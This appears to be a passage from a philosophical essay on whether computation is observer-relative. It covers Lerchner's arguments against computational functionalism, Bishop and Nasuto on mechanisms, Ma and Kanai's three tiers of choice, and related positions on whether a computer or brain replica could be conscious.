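One objection is that a mapmaker sounds like a little person inside the head who reads its symbols. Lerchner says that the mapmaker is the whole organism, which doesn't choose where to divide the world into states because its metabolism does this directly. But then a physical process can make the divisions without anyone already there to interpret them. He needs a reason why a metabolism can do this and a circuit can't, and he can't get it from the claim that every division needs a mapmaker. Giving that reason seems to require a large part of a theory of consciousness, though he maintains that his argument doesn't require a complete one.

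Step 3 has drawn criticism too. Alex Bogdan, quoted in *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, objects that making consciousness a condition for having concepts "risks deciding the issue by definition". If having a concept of red means having had experiences of red, then an unconscious machine has no concepts, but that definition doesn't establish whether the machine is unconscious. The essay itself objects that robots and language models affect the world by processing information, so processing must be more than a simulation. Lerchner can accept that they affect the world, because he attributes the effects to voltages and not to what the voltages stand for. The essay also grants that inner experience is a separate question.

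He also compares consciousness to photosynthesis. A graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis perfectly doesn't make any glucose, and he thinks a chip simulating a brain likewise doesn't make any experience. Ma and Kanai reply that producing glucose requires particular chemistry, whereas it is an open question whether consciousness does. The comparison doesn't settle that question. If consciousness depends on molecules, a simulated brain lacks it for the same reason that a simulated leaf makes no glucose, but if it depends on a coarser pattern of cause and effect, a computer might have that pattern.

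### Bishop and Nasuto on mechanisms

Most of Lerchner's argument concerns symbols, but Bishop and Nasuto argue that a functionalist can't escape it by talking only about mechanisms. They claim that describing a mechanism as computing still involves choices that physical facts alone don't settle, such as which physical states to count as the same, where the system ends, and how to match the mechanism to the computation. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver have proposed that the variables in a good model should correspond to parts and activities of the real mechanism, and the links between variables to causal relations. Bishop and Nasuto accept that this rules out some descriptions, but they think an observer still has to supply the ones that remain.

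They are right that the choices exist. In the two-bit machine, for example, we could draw the boundary around both registers or around y alone. The first system has four states and its own feedback. The second has two states and takes x as part of its input. But these are two true descriptions of different things, and choosing which thing to describe doesn't create its structure.

Bishop and Nasuto's own theory, which ties consciousness to metabolism, needs similar choices. A biologist who describes a metabolism must decide where the organism ends, which molecules count as food, and which changes count as self-maintenance. If choices like these made a description observer-relative, metabolism would be no better a basis for consciousness than computation. They could answer that a living cell makes its own membrane, so the biologist doesn't choose its boundary. That seems correct, but the person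 describing a transistor doesn't choose its threshold either.

Bishop and Nasuto come close to accepting this when they discuss the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, who distinguished signals from symbols. A signal, such as 5 volts in a circuit, is part of the physical world and has definite effects, while a symbol has a meaning. They allow that signals combined by AND, OR and NOT can still be part of the physical world. If so, a circuit's signals are organised before anyone gives them a meaning, and a functionalist needs only that organisation to answer the charge of observer-relativity.

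They also object that a mechanism's states have no significance for the mechanism itself. Roughly, things can go well or badly for an organism because it has to keep itself alive, but nothing matters to a circuit. This might be the real reason computers aren't conscious, but it would still be a reason if every computational description were as independent of observers as a stone's mass.

### Ma and Kanai's three tiers

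Ma and Kanai reply to all these critics by separating three kinds of choice that go into a computational description, which they call tiers. They number the tiers by how little each depends on an observer, not by the order in which a scientist makes the choices.

| Tier | What someone chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels | Calling a high voltage "1", "0" or "pain" |
| 2 | The system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to test | Describing a brain by the firing rates of its neurons or by their membrane voltages |
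| 3 | The grain, according to a rule about how the system responds | Taking the grain with the highest effective information |

Ma and Kanai concede that Searle, Putnam and Lerchner refute any view that makes consciousness depend on labels. They deny that the other two tiers reduce to labelling, arguing that a partition, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system. A partition is wrong if the causal relations it predicts fail to appear when someone intervenes, or if it hides stable relations that another partition reveals.

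An engineer who calls high voltages in Shagrir's device "pain" will make the same predictions as one who calls them "1". But an engineer who groups low voltages with high ones, and expects two inputs from that group always to produce an output from the same group, will be wrong when she tries one low input and one high one.

A grouping makes no predictions until someone adds a claim about it, in this case that the groups of the inputs determine the group of the output. Labels can also be wrong once someone adds a claim. If a neuroscientist writes "pain" beside a firing pattern and means that the patient is in pain whenever it occurs, the patient may prove her wrong. But the neuroscientist could replace the word with a number without losing anything from her description of how neurons affect one another, whereas a bad grouping would spoil that description.

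Ma and Kanai consider a reply from Lerchner's side. To decide which interventions to test, someone has to list the changes that count, and that list is itself an alphabet. Ma and Kanai respond that different lists lead to different predictions, some of which fail, whereas different labels never lead to different predictions. This shows that the choice of list is less arbitrary than the choice of labels. It is less clear that it shows the choice of partitions and interventions to be free of observers, and Ma and Kanai concede the most on this point.

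### Partitions that are not wrong

Ruling out some partitions can still leave more than one. Two of the three groupings of Shagrir's device pass every test, and so does the full description with three levels. The choice of interventions can also change which descriptions pass. Suppose we allow only low and high inputs, and count high inputs and middle outputs as 1. The device then computes XOR, since two low or two high inputs give 0 and one of each gives 1. Once we also allow middle inputs, this description fails, because two middle inputs also give a middle output.

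Ma and Kanai could call the XOR description incomplete because it leaves out some of what the device can do, but they can't require a description to survive every possible intervention. An input of 500 volts would destroy the device, so the AND description would fail too. Someone has to choose which interventions count, and Ma and Kanai admit that they have no principle for deriving that choice from the system's material alone. They claim only that once a scientist has made a well-tested choice of boundary, variables and interventions, the system's behaviour determines the rest.

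The device computes XOR if its inputs are always low or high, and this was true before anyone thought of describing it that way. An observer chooses which of several true conditional statements about the device to call "the computation", but doesn't make any of them true. This choice hardly matters for a gate, but a theory of consciousness has to specify which of the statements matter for experience.

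One option is to hold that a system is conscious if any acceptable partition of it has the right structure. Whether such a partition exists doesn't depend on anyone's choice. But this kind of theory may imply that one brain has several minds, and without strict conditions on which partitions are acceptable, it will imply that Putnam's rock has a mind too. The other option is a rule that selects a single partition, as in integrated information theory, but the rule then needs to be justified. Ma and Kanai say that the choice of rule depends on what one takes consciousness to be, and describe this as a residual observer-relativity.

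"Observer-relative" may be the wrong term for the choice of rule. Two scientists who choose different rules have different theories, at most one of which is right about the burnt man, whereas two engineers who name voltages differently don't disagree about anything. Ma and Kanai give the example of a dispute over whether the structure that matters for consciousness is in the back or the front of the cortex. Anatomists can tell the two regions apart without a theory of consciousness, and researchers can test whether activity in each changes when people's experiences change. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that the choice between single neurons and populations is harder to test. A rule could also be correct even if no experiment could show it, particularly for systems whose reports we don't know whether to trust.

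Ma and Kanai apply their criteria to an example of this last kind, the Beautiful Loop theory of consciousness. On this theory, a conscious system has a single model of its world, its possible interpretations compete to enter that model, and it shares its beliefs throughout its own parts. If engineers built such a system on a digital computer, its registers would change voltage in the same way whatever anyone called them. But the theory is about beliefs, which the modeller represents by certain variables, and they leave open whether those variables belong to the system or only to the modeller's description. A world model would fail their criteria if it existed only in what an outsider read off the machine, and the competition would fail if an external scheduler, rather than the beliefs themselves, ran it.

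### Positions between the two sides

Several philosophers accept some role for an observer without concluding that computation is useless or arbitrary. Schweizer agrees with Searle that nothing computes intrinsically, but he still wants computation to explain abilities such as using language. He thinks it can do so even if we are the ones who treat the brain's states as symbols, so he sees no threat to cognitive science. He also doesn't need Ma and Kanai's tiers, because he doesn't expect a computation to make anything conscious.

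Shagrir's device also fits Curtis-Trudel's view that computational claims aren't trivial once the context settles the labels. If an engineer connects the device to a motor that starts above 5 volts, "this is an AND gate" is natural and informative. If the motor starts above 2.5 volts, "this is an OR gate" is better. The motor's behavior differs between these contexts, as do the engineer's interests, so someone on Ma and Kanai's side could accept both statements as facts about the larger system. They would disagree with Curtis-Trudel if the engineer's interests were the only difference.

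Sprevak is a pluralist who allows that different explanations may need different notions of implementation. An engineer who wants to know why a program runs slowly needs to know how it uses memory, while a psychologist may need to know only the order of its steps. A pluralist doesn't have to find a single correct definition, but a functionalist still needs to know which notion to use for pain. If experience depends on implementing a computation, then one notion has to be correct for experience, whatever anybody is trying to explain.

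Michael Kirchhoff is more sceptical. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley* he defends using computational models to study the brain, but considers it problematic to claim further that neural systems literally compute. This fits Bishop and Nasuto's view that a model can be accurate without being what the brain is made of. A functionalist could still answer that an accurate model has to be accurate about something, and that this might be the organisation she has in mind.

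### How much of the dispute is about a word

Some definitions of computation require a user. Ma and Kanai discuss one from Horsman and colleagues (2014), which defines computing as using a physical system to model something abstract, by encoding a problem into the system and decoding the answer. Under this definition, a machine with no user doesn't compute, however it works inside. Ma and Kanai don't try to refute the definition. They say that readers who reserve "computation" for symbols that someone interprets can treat Ma and Kanai's theory as closely related to computational functionalism instead of as a version of it.

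Miłkowski defends the view that brains are information-processing mechanisms, and argues that practically all the popular objections to it misread it. That seems true of Searle's argument and of Lerchner's first two steps, at least when critics direct them at people who care about mechanisms. If everyone said "causal organisation" instead of "computation", Searle could still claim that nothing is a symbol without a user, and a functionalist could agree. Lerchner's charge of circularity would disappear, since causes existed long before anyone was conscious.

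But Lerchner would keep his conclusion. He defines computational functionalism as the view that experience comes entirely from abstract causal structure, whatever the substrate, and he would reject that view under any name. Suppose engineers built an electronic replica of the burnt man's brain, in which each chip affected its neighbours as the corresponding neuron had. Lerchner would say that the replica feels no pain, because the chips copy the neurons' electrical signals but not their metabolism. He gives the same answer to Chalmers's thought experiment about gradually replacing neurons with chips. He writes that the loss of experience is not mysterious, because the engineers have simply removed what it needs. This doesn't explain what the man would feel when half his neurons were chips and he still complained of pain in his hand.

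Ma and Kanai leave open whether such a replica would be in pain. Neither changing the word nor arguing about labels settles what the replica would have to be like physically to be in pain. Lerchner accepts that an artificial system with the right physical constitution could be conscious, so he might agree that the replica was in pain if the engineers also copied enough of the neurons' chemistry.
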